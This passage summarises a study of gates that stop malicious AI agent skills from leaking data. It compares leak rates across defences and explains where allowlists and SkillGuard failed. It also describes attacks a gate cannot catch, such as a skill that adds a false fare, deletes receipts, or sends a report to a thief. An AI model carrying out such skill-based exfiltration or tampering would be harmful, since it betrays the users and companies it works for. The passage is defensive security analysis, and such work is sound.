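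Gao and colleagues tested the design with pairs of malicious and harmless skills on several agents. Across the four main combinations of agent and model, data leaked in 27.5% of attack runs with no gate, 15.8% with a fixed list of permitted servers modelled on AgentBound, and none with tickets. The fixed list failed mainly when an attack used a server that the company had approved. In a separate test with Claude Code, SkillGuard let 22.2% of attack runs through because it checked the kind of command but not its destination. Tickets blocked no harmless skill, and agents finished the harmless tasks about as often with tickets (68.4% of runs) as without a gate (66.7%). Drafting takes one model call for each task and skill, plus a retry if the first draft fails.

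These are the best results for any design that treats the skill as hostile, but the test favoured the design in two ways. First, the gate could read the legitimate uploads because they were unencrypted, while the attacks used encryption. On an ordinary network most legitimate traffic is encrypted too, and the gate would hold it back unless the company arranged to decrypt it. Second, the record of what each task should deliver fixed all three conditions in advance, so the model only had to connect them to lines in the skill. The study therefore shows that a gate can enforce a good policy, but provides little evidence that a model can write one.

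Even a perfect gate would let some harm through. A skill could add a false taxi fare to an otherwise valid report, or delete the receipts without sending anything. If the employee emailed the report as usual, the gate, like a firewall, would identify only the mail service as the recipient, so a valid report addressed to a thief could meet all three conditions. The gate also needs the right recipient as an input. Gao and colleagues supplied it for every task in their study, and someone at a company would have to supply it for each kind of work the company gives to an agent.
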